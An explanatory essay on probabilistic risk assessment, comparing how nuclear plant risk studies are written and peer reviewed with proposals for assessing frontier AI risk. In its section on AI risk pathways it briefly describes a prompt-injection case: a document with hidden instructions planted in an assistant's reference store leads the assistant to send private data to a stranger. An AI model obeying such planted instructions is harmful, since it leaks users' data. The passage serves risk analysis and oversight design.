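# Who should run probabilistic risk assessments of frontier AI, and who should check them

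## What a probabilistic risk assessment is and why its author matters

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a method for estimating the risk from a complex system. An assessment's author lists the ways the system could cause serious harm, then estimates how likely each is and how bad it would be. Nuclear plant owners, space agencies and chemical manufacturers use PRA for accidents that are too rare for their likelihood to be estimated by counting past cases.

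Frontier AI systems are the most capable general-purpose AI models. Some of the harms that researchers fear from them, such as help with a biological weapon or an attack on a power grid, have few or no precedents. Several groups have proposed using probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) to estimate those risks. A public regulator with legal power over the companies that train these models could then compare the estimate with a limit and allow or forbid a model's release.

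The person who writes a probabilistic risk assessment makes many choices that shape its estimate. Developers (the companies that train the models) know their own systems best, but they also earn money by releasing them. How far a regulator can trust the estimate therefore depends a good deal on who wrote it and who checked it.

### Three questions

The nuclear industry's working definition of risk comes from two consultants. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, broke the question "What is the risk?" into three: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences are if it does happen. The answers fill a table. Each row holds a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and a measure of the damage *x*, and the risk is the whole set of rows:

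R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

Kaplan and Garrick object to the common definition of risk as probability times consequence. A 1-in-10 chance of ten deaths and a 1-in-a-million chance of a million deaths both give one expected death, but few people would treat them alike. To show this difference, the analyst sorts the scenarios by severity and adds up their probabilities, starting with the worst. The result is a curve that shows the chance of at least a given level of damage. Because the analyst is also unsure of the underlying frequencies, the full version is a family of curves, one for each degree of confidence.

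Probability here means a degree of belief, which Kaplan and Garrick distinguish from "frequency", the result of repeated trials. An analyst can therefore put a probability on something that has never happened, but the number depends on what the analyst knows. In their example, a man in Los Angeles had a rattlesnake in his mailbox. He would have said there was no risk in reaching inside, and anyone who knew about the snake would have disagreed. They add that two rational people with identical evidence must arrive at the same figure. That condition is hard to meet, because a developer and an outsider seldom have identical evidence about a model, and two specialists with the same documents still bring different experience to them.

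The list of scenarios can also be incomplete. Kaplan and Garrick add a row for everything nobody has thought of, and the analyst estimates its probability from the years of operation without such a surprise. This does little when an analyst has thought of a scenario but assumes part of it away. TEPCO, the owner of the Fukushima Daiichi plant, had estimated the frequency of core damage there at about 1 in a million per reactor per year at full power, according to the National Research Council's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2014), an appendix to its study of the 2011 accident. TEPCO's analysts considered a loss of electrical power, but they assessed each reactor separately and assumed that a neighbouring unit could supply electricity. After the earthquake and tsunami, Units 1, 2 and 3 had no such supply. Japanese plant PRAs of the time also left out external events, including earthquakes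 and tsunamis.

### Event trees, fault trees and expert elicitation

An event tree starts from something going wrong, such as a ruptured pipe that reduces a reactor's cooling water (Lochbaum 2017, *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*), and follows what happens next. The tree splits at each safety system, depending on whether the system works or fails, and every path ends in either a safe recovery or damage to the reactor core (US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), *Event tree*). The analyst multiplies the probabilities along each path and adds up the results for the paths that end in core damage. In the NRC's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)*, a Level 1 PRA estimates the frequency of core damage, a Level 2 PRA goes on to estimate releases of radioactivity, and a Level 3 PRA estimates the resulting injuries, deaths and economic losses.

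A fault tree works in the other direction, from one failure, such as an emergency pump that does not start, back to the combinations of causes that could produce it: no electrical power, a stuck valve, or an operator's mistake together with a broken alarm. If the analyst knows how often motors and valves fail, they can calculate the chance that the whole pump system fails.

When nobody knows those rates, analysts use expert elicitation, a structured procedure for getting probability estimates from specialists. In one common form, the Delphi technique, specialists give their estimates separately, see where they differ and why, and then revise them. Expert elicitation lets others see the reasons behind an estimate, but it cannot supply evidence that the specialists do not have.

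### How PRA has been adapted to AI

Developers already test their models for dangerous abilities. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue that a capability score is an input to a risk estimate, not a measure of risk. A high score on a hacking test does not show who would attack, which target they would choose or whether the attack would succeed. According to the paper, a risk model needs both a causal scenario that runs from the source of danger to the harm and an estimate of likelihood and severity that follows the steps of that scenario.

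The Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment has turned these ideas into a procedure. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and a spreadsheet workbook for applying it. At the time of writing, the workbook was an early version in initial user testing. The researchers chose breadth over depth because they think a mediocre answer to the right question is often worth more than an excellent answer to the wrong one.

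The assessor (whoever writes the assessment) begins by looking for hazards, with the help of a taxonomy that has four main branches:

- capabilities, such as planning or reasoning;
- domain knowledge, such as biochemistry or computer security;
- affordances, meaning the inputs, tools and surroundings through which the system acts, such as internet access;
- impact domains, where harm finally lands: individuals, society or the biosphere.

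For each entry, the assessor imagines the property at the highest level plausible for the system, holds the others fixed, and works out what harm becomes possible. Wisakanto and colleagues also want assessors to consider harm from abilities nobody wanted, such as devising a fraud, and from poor performance at tasks people rely on, such as managing a power station. They expect the larger harms to come from unwanted abilities, which ordinary accuracy tests are poorly suited to detect. Deeper versions of the assessment also consider combinations of properties, such as security knowledge together with privileged access to a network.

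Assessors then describe each hazard as a risk pathway, a chain of causes from a property of the model to a harm. In one example, an AI assistant adds outside documents to its store of reference material, and an attacker plants one with hidden instructions. Later, while answering a routine question, the assistant retrieves the instructions and sends private data to a stranger. Assessors can build such a chain forwards from the capability, as in an event tree, or backwards from the harm, as in a fault tree.

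For each pathway, the assessor picks a severity band and a likelihood band. The six severity bands run from at least one death or $10 million of damage up to at least 500 million deaths or $400 trillion. The nine likelihood bands run from a chance of at least 1 in 10 down to practically impossible, and most span a factor of ten. A lookup table converts each pair of bands into a risk level from 0 to 9. An event that kills at least 700 people and has a chance between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 gets level 6, and so does a global catastrophe with a chance between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a million. Whoever drew up the table had to decide how to weigh a catastrophe against a smaller but more probable disaster, and that decision does not depend on the properties of any particular model.

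Wisakanto and colleagues lean towards caution when they combine results. They report the highest risk level found in each group of scenarios, so that mild scenarios cannot dilute a severe one. They also use the highest well-justified estimate when assessors still disagree after discussing their reasons. Another team could take the median of the same estimates and publish a lower figure.

To find the likelihood of a pathway, the assessor divides it into steps and estimates each step on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened. Wisakanto and colleagues give a simplified version with three factors:

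P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misused, given capability) × P(harm, given misuse)

They warn that the steps may influence one another and that the number of opportunities for misuse matters. A model with an unusual capability may attract people who want to abuse it, so an assessor who estimates the second factor from the record of weaker models will underestimate it.

### Why AI leaves more to judgement than a reactor does

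Kaplan and Garrick give the example of an assessor estimating how often the turbine at one power plant will trip, or shut down unexpectedly. The assessor has general knowledge of the turbine's design, a count of trips at this plant and similar counts from other plants. The assessor combines them using Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence. As the counts grow, they outweigh the assessor's initial beliefs.

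Assessors have almost no past catastrophes caused by frontier models to count. Touzet and colleagues argue that uncertainty about AI is mostly a lack of knowledge, and they list missing historical data and outsiders' lack of access to the models among the main reasons. New models also differ from old ones, so even a long record of safe use would be weak evidence that a new model is safe. The final estimate therefore stays close to the assessor's initial opinion.

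An engineer who has no failure record for a whole system can often estimate its risk from its parts. In an example from Wisakanto and colleagues, the engineer maps how the generators, transformers and breakers in an electricity network connect, then combines their known failure rates. A neural network has no equivalent parts. Training adjusts a vast number of numerical settings together, and developers have no blueprint showing which settings produce which behaviour. An engineer drawing a fault tree for "the model helps with a dangerous request" would soon have to stop, because nobody has failure rates for the lower-level causes.

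Behaviour also shifts with context. A model that refuses a request in a laboratory test may comply when it has different tools, different instructions or a more persistent user, and developers keep changing their models through further training and new releases. A model may also have a capability that testers fail to bring out. Suppose that red-teamers, who attack a model's safeguards to test them, get past a filter in 30 per cent of attempts. Wisakanto and colleagues treat such a result as partial evidence for one step of a pathway, which the assessor must weigh by how closely the test resembled real use, and two careful assessors could weigh it differently.

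They concede that the resulting risk levels will be imprecise and may not be perfectly reproducible. But they argue that an order-of-magnitude estimate with written reasons gives decision-makers more information than a bare statement that a harm is "plausible", and that such estimates can help regulators judge a system against a fixed limit on risk.

### How small differences add up

A made-up example shows how much an estimate can depend on who makes it. Two assessors estimate the yearly probability that someone will use a certain model to cause a certain disaster, and the second sets every factor at one third of the first assessor's value.

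| Step | First assessor | Second assessor |
|---|---|---|
| The capability exists | 0.5 | 0.167 |
| Someone misuses it, given the capability | 0.02 a year | 0.0067 a year |
| Harm follows, given misuse | 0.1 | 0.033 |
| Result | 1 in 1,000 a year | about 1 in 27,000 a year |

The two assessments differ by a factor of three at each of three steps, so their final estimates differ by a factor of 27. With a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year, the regulator would forbid the model under the first assessment and permit it under the second. Neither assessor need be dishonest, since with so little data a threefold disagreement over any one step would be unremarkable. A pathway with five such steps would widen the gap to a factor of 243. Broad likelihood bands do not remove the problem, because estimates that differ by a factor of 27 cannot fall in the same tenfold band.

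Errors in opposite directions would partly cancel, but an assessor with a stake in the answer is likely to lean the same way at every step. This is the main reason to care who the author is. Wisakanto and colleagues call the assessor's competence, honesty and independence of incentives crucial, and warn that the wrong incentives could degrade the estimates systematically. They also require a written record of the assumptions, the quality of the evidence and the effect of changing key assumptions. With that record, a second person can challenge the 0.0067, which they could not do if they saw only "1 in 27,000".

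People who assess reactor risk disagree too, despite having better data. Devanney, who writes a blog critical of nuclear PRA, compares plant owners' and the NRC's calculations of how much each of five equipment faults at American plants raised the chance of core damage. The two figures differed by more than a factor of ten in every case, and in one the NRC's was 800 times the owner's. Devanney takes the numbers second-hand from Lochbaum, and five faults, all among the more serious, are too few to show the typical gap. But they do suggest that two authors can disagree even when they follow the same rules and study the same fault.

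### Four roles

The question "Who should do the risk assessment?" covers four jobs that different people can hold. Someone sets the rules on which harms count, over what period, by what method, and how much risk is too much. The assessor writes the assessment. A reviewer checks its scenarios, evidence and numbers. Then someone decides whether the developer may go ahead, and on what conditions.

Standard risk management already separates some of these. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) follows the usual sequence, in which an organisation sets its criteria during planning, then analyses the risk, and then judges the result against the criteria. Kaplan and Garrick give a reason for keeping the decision separate from the estimate. They argue that no risk is acceptable in isolation, because a sensible person accepts a risk only for the benefits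 that come with it, and only if there is no safer way to get them. A risk figure doesn't include information about those benefits or the alternatives.

Touzet and colleagues sketch one possible division of labour, in which regulators require the risk modelling, developers carry it out, independent experts audit it, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance. Other divisions are possible, and some are plainly hazardous. In the invented case above, a developer who also set the rules could choose a limit of 1 in 500 and pass even with the first assessor's higher estimate. If the developer wrote the assessment and nobody reviewed it, it could meet the stricter limit of 1 in 10,000 by estimating each factor a little too low.

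## How nuclear plant risk assessments are written and reviewed

The United States has changed who writes and who reviews nuclear PRAs over the past fifty years. Government bodies sponsored the first full PRA of reactors. Today plant owners write the PRAs of their own plants, specialists drawn mostly from the same industry review them, and the NRC concentrates on the parts that look doubtful.

### Government studies

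A 1954 law gave the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the NRC's predecessor, the conflicting duties of interesting private companies in nuclear power and protecting the public from accidents. In 1970 and 1971, small-scale tests in Idaho suggested that emergency cooling systems might not work well enough after a pipe break. According to *Perspective on NRC's PRA Policy Statement* (2006), a history by the NRC's Office of the Inspector General, the AEC tried to keep the results from the public and from Congress. They came out anyway, and Senator John Pastore asked the AEC for a quantified evaluation of reactor safety. The AEC's first response contained no probabilities, so in the summer of 1972 the agency started again under Norman Rasmussen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

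By the time Rasmussen's team published the *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400) in 1975, Congress had split up the AEC and given its regulatory work to the new NRC. The team used event trees and fault trees to estimate the chance of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. The study's executive summary compared nuclear risks with more familiar ones, which made the nuclear risks look very small.

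The study drew heavy criticism. A panel of the American Physical Society objected that its estimates of deaths covered only the first 24 hours after an accident and so left out later cancers. After hearings in Congress, the NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis, which reported in September 1978. The group found that Rasmussen's team had made the study of reactor safety more rational and identified many of the ways an accident could unfold, but had greatly understated the uncertainty in its probabilities. The team had too little data, could not quantify common-cause failures (one event that disables several pieces of equipment at once) and had used some poor statistical methods. The group also found that the executive summary did not fairly represent the full report. In January 1979 the NRC accepted these findings, stopped endorsing the summary and told its staff not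 to use the study's results uncritically.

Two months later, one of the reactors at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident followed a type of sequence that Rasmussen's team had named as a significant contributor to risk. President Carter's commission called for further study of accident probabilities, and the NRC's own inquiry called for more quantitative risk assessment and criticized the agency for being slow to use it. The accident therefore restored the method's reputation, though it could not show whether its probability estimates were right. In 1982 a consultancy, Science Applications, judged the probabilities in WASH-1400 to be too low, but the industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations thought Science Applications' figures were too high by a factor of 30.

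The NRC's research office surveyed the PRAs completed by 1984. The typical estimate for severe core damage was around once in 10,000 reactor-years, and the office noted that there had been too few accidents to validate such a figure directly. It put the uncertainty at about a factor of ten for accidents that start inside the plant, excluding uncertainty about the models themselves, and at a factor of 10 to 30 in either direction for earthquakes, fires and floods.

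### Plant owners become the authors

In its 1985 policy on severe accidents, the NRC concluded that operating plants posed no undue risk. It also said that PRAs had found weak points specific to individual plants, some of which owners could fix cheaply. A government study of a typical reactor would miss such weak points. In Generic Letter 88-20, sent in November 1988, the NRC therefore asked every company licensed to run a plant to examine its own plant for vulnerabilities.

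The NRC wanted licensees to understand how a severe accident would unfold at their plants, to learn which sequences were most likely, and to reduce those probabilities where necessary by changing equipment or procedures. A licensee learns more from carrying out a study than from being given one, so there was a safety argument for having licensees write their own. The letter let them choose the method. All of them chose PRA, according to Lochbaum (2000) in *Failing the Grade*, a critical report for the advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists.

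While the licensees worked on their own studies, the NRC completed new PRAs of five plants, including the two that Rasmussen's team had analysed. The resulting 1990 report, NUREG-1150, used better data and methods than WASH-1400 and estimated the likelihood of a core melt at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 per plant per year. A separate committee peer-reviewed it. The NRC then had detailed studies of five plants by its own experts and less uniform studies of all the others by their owners.

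In a 1995 policy statement, the NRC committed to using PRA in all regulatory matters, as far as methods and data allowed, alongside the older deterministic analysis, which tests whether a plant survives a fixed list of severe scenarios. The stated aims included justifying new safety requirements and removing existing ones that were stricter than the risk warranted. An owner with a low risk estimate could now ask to test a pump less often or inspect fewer pipes, which saved money. Owners who had once written PRAs to find weak points for their own benefit now had a financial interest in finding few.

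### From the owner's model to the NRC's decision

The NRC holds the licensee primarily responsible for a plant's safety, a principle it restated in 2026 in *The United States of America Tenth National Report*. The licensee's engineers and contractors build the PRA and are supposed to update it as the plant's equipment and procedures change.

Analysts write a nuclear plant's probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) to a standard that the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) first published in 2002 and now issues jointly with the American Nuclear Society (ANS). The standard divides a PRA into technical elements, such as the analysis of plant systems or of human error, and sets high-level and more detailed requirements for each. The licensee grades its own PRA against every detailed requirement in scope and records where the supporting evidence is.

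A peer review team then does the same grading independently. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), a trade association whose members include the plant owners, writes the instructions for these reviews. The team assigns each detailed requirement a "capability category", which records how far that part of the PRA can support a regulatory application. A PRA may be good enough to rank valves by importance but too crude to justify a longer repair time for an emergency generator.

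*Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Risk-Informed Activities*, usually called Regulatory Guide 1.200, describes one approach to PRA that NRC staff have agreed in advance to accept, though licensees may propose another. Its third revision dates from December 2020. If a licensee follows the guide, the NRC's reviewers do not need to examine the whole PRA in depth and can focus on the key assumptions and the peer reviewers' concerns, according to the notice announcing the revision (NRC, 2020).

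This arrangement saves the regulator a great deal of work, but it also makes the peer review more important. If the peer reviewers miss a weak point, the NRC's staff will not learn of it from their report. The staff may still look deeper, but the guide is meant to make that unnecessary in ordinary cases.

Even a sound PRA is only one input to the decision. *PRA and Risk-Informed Decision Making at the NRC* (Siu, 2020) describes five considerations that the staff weigh together: existing regulations, layers of defence that back one another up, safety margins, the risk estimate, and the means of monitoring performance afterwards. Siu was then the NRC's senior technical adviser on PRA, but was speaking for himself. An error in the risk estimate does less damage than it would if the estimate were the only test, because a plant must keep its containment building and backup pumps however low the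 calculated risk.

Industry also writes many of the methods that the NRC endorses. In June 2026, the NRC issued a guide on using risk information to evaluate changes to a plant, which endorsed a methodology from the NEI with some clarifications by NRC staff (NRC, 2026). The companies that write the assessments also draft many of the rules, though the regulator can amend or reject them.

### Who sits on a peer review team

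The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Performance of PRA Peer Reviews Using the ASME/ANS Advanced Non-LWR PRA Standard* (2020) gives the procedure for peer reviewing risk assessments of reactors cooled by something other than ordinary water. A companion guide, NEI 17-07, covers the water-cooled reactors that make up the existing American fleet. The 2020 procedure shows how much of the review the licensee controls.

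The licensee requests the peer review through an owners' group, a vendor or an industry consortium, and defines its scope. A team usually has two to eight members from utilities, vendors and contractors. Each member needs a degree in engineering, science or mathematics (or equivalent experience), at least five years in the nuclear field, and three years working on PRA or the technical area under review. Members should normally have taken part in an earlier peer review, at least as observers. The team as a whole must cover every technical element. The team leader and the licensee pick the members together. The licensee sees their CVs and has final responsibility for approving each member.

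Only people who worked on a PRA are automatically excluded from reviewing it. An employee of the same company from another plant may serve as a reviewer, and so may a contractor doing other work for the licensee. The Nuclear Energy Institute argues that it is hard to combine absolute independence with enough technical expertise. It is stricter about newly developed methods, which must have more than one reviewer. Neither a method's authors nor anyone whose immediate supervisor is an author may review it.

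For one type of hazard at one plant, the team may spend up to four weeks reading documents and then about a week on site. Members inspect the rooms and equipment that the PRA describes, question the licensee's analysts and ask them to rerun the model with different assumptions. A licensee representative may sit with the team to answer questions but must leave while the members agree on their grades. The licensee cannot withhold a document for being commercially secret, but it may insist on showing it only on site or on a dedicated computer. It also comments on the draft report before the team delivers the final version.

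The reviewers record problems as "facts and observations" and classify each as either a finding, which bears on whether the PRA is adequate, or a suggestion. The licensee then either revises the PRA or documents why the issue is acceptable. To close a finding formally, the licensee brings in reviewers who had no part in the correction to check whether it resolves the problem. If the correction amounts to a substantially new method, the changed part needs a follow-on peer review. Open findings stay on the record, and later teams must consider them when reviewing a related PRA, such as a fire PRA that reuses the same model of the plant's systems.

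The NEI describes the main review as a one-time evaluation, which a licensee repeats on a large scale only after substantial changes. Between reviews, the quality of the PRA depends on the licensee's own process for keeping it current, which the peer reviewers examine only once.

### How the NRC checks for itself

The NRC uses its own risk models, called Standardized Plant Analysis Risk (SPAR) models, as well as the licensees'. Its Office of Nuclear Regulatory Research maintains the SPAR models, and the Idaho National Laboratory does most of the updating. NRC analysts use them to judge how serious a safety lapse was, to study events that could have led to an accident, and to check licensees' requests for changes. Devanney could compare owners' figures with the NRC's only because the NRC calculates its own.

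SPAR models have a standard layout and start from industry-average failure rates, so one analyst can move between plants easily. They are less detailed than a good licensee PRA, at least to begin with. The NRC adds detail over time and compares its models with the licensees' where it can. The comparison reveals differences that need explaining, but it makes the two models less independent. If a licensee has left something out and the NRC changes its model to match, the omission will appear in both.

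The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Evaluation of NRC's Use of Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2006), carried out by the consultancy Scientech, examined the regulator's own PRA tools rather than the licensees' assessments. It found that the NRC was using PRA appropriately overall and generally followed good practice. But the agency's regional analysts sometimes worked with SPAR models whose latest changes nobody had yet fully documented, in some cases for a month or more, and the NRC had no formal written procedure for maintaining the models.

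Scientech found a similar problem with SAPHIRE, the software that calculates the results. An earlier version had been formally verified, but the developers checked later versions mainly by comparing their results with those of the old one, because they thought full documentation would take money away from testing. Scientech pointed out that this comparison would not test features the old version lacked. These were record-keeping faults, and the auditors did not show that they had caused any wrong regulatory decision. Still, the NRC was not meeting documentation practices that the ASME standard already set out for licensees. NRC officials agreed with the findings. By July 2008 the inspector general had closed the recommendation on maintaining the models, but the one on fully verifying the software remained open because the NRC had not finished the work, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector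 General's *Status of Recommendations* (2008).

The research office also investigates where the usual methods fall short. Siu describes how NRC researchers compared the Fukushima accident with what a typical American PRA of about 2011 would have covered. Like TEPCO's, such a PRA treated each reactor separately. It also assumed the reactor was running at power. It covered only the actions of staff on the site, whereas at Fukushima people far from the site intervened in decisions about seawater cooling and venting.

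The researchers also found models that were too pessimistic. PRAs commonly assumed that losing all electrical power, without recovery, would immediately lead to core damage. An NRC analysis of an American plant in that condition estimated that damage would begin after one hour. At Fukushima, damage began after 19, 89 and 52 hours in the three reactors. Assuming the worst can draw attention and training away from the steps that operators could take before damage begins.

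The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards provides a check from outside the NRC's staff. Congress established the committee, and its members, mostly experienced engineers and scientists, advise the NRC's commissioners on major safety questions. In 1991 the committee wrote to the NRC's chairman with concerns about the quality of PRAs, although it accepted that the method was useful. It also reviewed the 2020 revision of Regulatory Guide 1.200, which lets licensees adopt new PRA methods after a peer review. According to an NRC transcript, an NRC manager told the committee that this was one of the revision's key elements. The committee does not check every plant's PRA, so it influences PRAs mainly through the rules for writing and reviewing them.

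These checks don't guarantee a good decision. In 2001, for example, the NRC used risk estimates to justify letting the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio keep running for several weeks. The plant's reactor lid turned out to be severely corroded.

### Where a PRA is compulsory

Most American reactors are licensed under the older rules in Part 50 of the NRC's regulations, which contain no general requirement to maintain a PRA. Their owners did PRAs in response to Generic Letter 88-20 and maintain them because many optional programmes depend on them. For example, a licensee that wants to use risk information to change its testing schedule must show that its PRA is good enough for that purpose.

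Companies that use the newer combined licence, under Part 52, must produce a PRA and describe it when they apply, complete a fuller version before loading fuel, and maintain it afterwards. Units 3 and 4 at the Vogtle plant in Georgia are the only reactors operating under such a licence.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, has criticised this gap. It wanted the NRC to examine the benefits of requiring PRAs for natural hazards such as earthquakes and floods, according to Power Magazine's *GAO*. Voluntary use has one advantage for quality, since the NRC can refuse a request that rests on a poor PRA. But a licensee that expects an unfavourable result need not commission one.

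### Twin plants with different risks

Lochbaum, a nuclear engineer, examined the studies that licensees had submitted under Generic Letter 88-20. He looked for plants of nearly identical design, whose calculated risks should have been close.

| Plants | What they shared | What their owners reported |
|---|---|---|
| Callaway and Wolf Creek | The same blueprints and materials | A flood in the same numbered room was 10 times as likely to cause core damage at Callaway, and a small pipe break 20 times |
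| Indian Point 2 and 3 | Designer and site, but different owners | Core damage was 27 per cent more likely at unit 3 |
| Watts Bar and Sequoyah | Designer and owner | Core damage was first 13 times as likely at Watts Bar, then twice as likely after recalculation |

The Indian Point difference is well within the uncertainty that the NRC's researchers estimated for PRAs in 1984. The other differences are harder to dismiss. Lochbaum attributes the Callaway result to different methods and assumptions, and he thinks these made it impossible to say which plant was safer, or even which hazards mattered most within each plant. The Watts Bar figure shows how much one owner's estimate could change when its analysts revised their work.

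Lochbaum's main explanation was that no standard existed. Plant owners did not even agree on what counted as core damage. Some defined it by the water level in the reactor and others by the temperature or oxidation of the fuel's metal casing. The NRC had acknowledged in 1998 that it had neither written a formal PRA standard nor endorsed anyone else's.

Lochbaum also listed assumptions that made the results too favourable. Owners assumed in their PRAs that plants met all the safety rules, although licensees were reporting more than a thousand violations a year. They also left out design errors, of which the industry had reported 3,540 between 1985 and 1994. When Lochbaum raised this at a public meeting in 1999, the NRC's head of research agreed that it was a recognised weakness, but said that design errors were unsuited to probabilities because they were not random events, and a plant either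 had one or did not. If probability means a degree of belief, as Kaplan and Garrick use it, that reply is unconvincing. An assessor who does not know whether a plant has a hidden flaw can still estimate the chance that it does, and could reasonably have started with the ten years of reports.

Human error was another weak point. Researchers in Idaho found that it made up 5 to 8 per cent of the risk in PRAs, but contributed on average over 90 per cent of the importance of the event in 20 real incidents. The two percentages measure different things, because the second comes only from cases in which something had already gone wrong. A more direct criticism is that the PRAs omitted most of the human failings that the researchers found in the incidents.

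One of Lochbaum's examples is a study that the NRC itself commissioned. He and another engineer had raised concerns with the NRC about the pool that holds used fuel at the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania, so he was a party to the dispute. The study assumed that workers would begin to restore cooling as soon as the water reached 125 degrees Fahrenheit. The two engineers pointed out that the workers had no instruments for reading the temperature. By Lochbaum's account, the NRC kept the assumption, which lowered the calculated probability by a factor of at least 10 and perhaps 100. If his account is right, a public body with no plant to run made the kind of favourable assumption that critics expect from an owner.

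The industry and the NRC have since addressed the complaint about standards. The ASME standard appeared two years after *Failing the Grade*. In 2004 the NRC's commissioners approved a phased plan to improve PRA quality, and the agency built peer review into it, according to the NRC's *RG 1.200, Revision 3 Briefing for the ACRS Full Committee* (2020). Lochbaum's comparisons therefore describe PRAs that owners wrote without a common standard or routine peer review. They are poor evidence about the quality of American PRAs today, and repeating them with current models would help show how much the standard has achieved.

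A further objection, which the standard does not address, is that the industry is reviewing itself. Reviewers come from companies with the same interest in low risk estimates and light regulation, and a reviewer at one plant may have colleagues whose own PRA is next in line. The reply is that few people outside the industry know enough to do the work. Reviewers also have to grade each requirement separately and give reasons, so NRC staff can spot lenient grades. This is a reasonable safeguard against reviewers who go easy on a colleague, but a weaker one against assumptions that the whole profession shares. For example, a reviewer in 2010 who compared a PRA with the usual practice would have had no reason to object that it treated each reactor on a site separately.

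### The British arrangement

In the United Kingdom, too, the licensee writes the safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the plant is safe enough to operate. The safety case includes a PRA. The licence conditions also require the licensee to have its own arrangements for assessing safety cases and to take advice from a nuclear safety committee.

The Office for Nuclear Regulation then assesses the case against its published Safety Assessment Principles, which include numerical targets for risk. Its inspectors read a sample of the case, chosen according to the hazard and their own concerns, and they can ask for more. Even if the licensee meets the numerical targets, it must also show that it has reduced risks as far as is reasonably practicable.

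American and British nuclear regulators differ mainly in how they decide what to examine. American staff rely on a detailed technical standard and an industry peer review, while British inspectors rely more on their own judgement about which parts of the licensee's argument to test. The British approach suits unusual designs because inspectors can pursue whatever issues the argument raises, but it requires a regulator with enough experienced specialists to know which questions to ask.

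### Changes in 2025 and 2026

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300 to reform the NRC. The order criticised the agency for guarding against remote risks without proper regard for the costs. It gave the NRC at most 18 months to decide on an application to build and operate a new reactor, and it called for a wholesale revision of the agency's regulations. It also directed the NRC to cut the staff and functions of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to the legal minimum, and to confine the committee's licensing reviews to issues that are truly novel or noteworthy. In a notice above its *Endorsement of ASME/ANS RA-S-1.4 Probabilistic Risk Assessment Standard*, the NRC lists the order's tasks among the critical work that would continue during a lapse in government funding.

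The order came during a dispute over the NRC's independence. In February 2025 another executive order had brought the significant regulations of independent agencies under White House review. In June the president dismissed Christopher Hanson, an NRC commissioner, who said his removal was without cause and illegal. Critics fear that commissioners who can lose their jobs this way will hesitate to refuse a licence. Supporters of the changes reply that an elected president should control the executive branch, and that years of delay to new reactors also do harm. Whichever side is right, the process described above depends on the regulator being willing to reject a PRA, because the licensee controls much of the earlier work.

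The NRC has also completed Part 53, a new licensing route for commercial reactors of any type. Its central requirement is that an applicant carry out a PRA, other systematic risk evaluations, or a combination of the two (Reckley, 2026, *A Perspective on Systematic Risk Evaluations*). These other evaluations include long-established engineering methods in which a team works through a design part by part, asking how each part could fail and what would follow. Applicants must still show that the overall risk meets objectives acceptable to the NRC, but they may propose their own risk measures for NRC approval.

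One reason for the flexibility is that some new reactors are small and contain far less radioactive material than a conventional plant. If the worst plausible accident would cause little harm, it matters less whether it happens once in 10,000 years or once in a million. An earlier draft of Part 53 included a formal alternative to PRA for designs whose worst case would expose people off site to no more than 2.5 rem of radiation in the first year, but the NRC dropped it from the final rule. A similar proposal, described in a letter the NRC has released, would divide power reactors into two tiers by whether an unmitigated accident would give someone at the site boundary more or less than 25 rem.

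A worst-case assessment is simpler to review than a PRA because it needs no failure rates, but it is only as good as the choice of worst case. For a reactor, the amount of radioactive material on site physically limits the harm, and the reviewer can check that amount.

### What carries over to AI

An AI regulator could copy several parts of this system without waiting for better data. It could require the developer to grade its own assessment against a published list of requirements, then have reviewers grade it again on each requirement and give their reasons. It could track each finding until someone other than the author confirms that the problem is solved. It could also commission a few detailed assessments of its own, as the NRC did with NUREG-1150, so that its staff would have something to compare with the developers' figures.

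Failure data are much harder to copy. All commercial power reactors now operating in the United States are one of two basic types, both cooled by ordinary water, so a pump failure at one plant is evidence about similar pumps at dozens of others. The industry has collected such evidence for decades, and frontier AI has nothing comparable.

Siu uses floods to show the value and limits of a long record. At one point on the Potomac River near Washington, there were 12 major floods between 1932 and 2019. An analyst with no prior opinion would use this record to estimate about 0.14 major floods a year, with 90 per cent confidence that the true rate lies between 0.08 and 0.21. The highest flood reached 28 feet, so the record contains no cases of a 40-foot flood, which might be the one that matters to a power station. To estimate how often a flood that high would occur, the analyst has to extrapolate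 or ask experts. Most estimates of AI catastrophe also have no recorded cases to draw on and depend on extrapolation or expert judgment.

The nuclear standard also took a long time to write. WASH-1400 appeared in 1975 and the first ASME standard in 2002, after licensees had produced PRAs for every operating plant and critics had compared the results. Reactors with unfamiliar coolants still lack fully settled guidance. ASME and the ANS published a standard for them in 2021, and the NRC endorsed it for a two-year trial in 2022. In August 2026 the agency issued a revised version, *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Non-Light Water Reactor Risk-Informed Activities* (2026), again for trial use. Those reactors are much more like existing plants than a frontier model is like anything risk analysts have studied.

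The supply of reviewers may be the most awkward difference between nuclear power and frontier AI. A nuclear licensee can borrow experienced PRA analysts from other plants, and plant owners lose little if competitors see details such as how their pumps are connected. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and they compete over the technical details that a reviewer would need to see. Industry peer review for frontier AI would have to either let rivals inspect each other's systems or find reviewers elsewhere.

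## Choosing who writes the assessment of a frontier AI system

Frontier AI developers currently assess their own models. The leading companies have published policies that set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model needs extra safeguards. Their own staff test whether a model has reached a threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy around risk reports, in which the company itself describes its models' risks and its safeguards.

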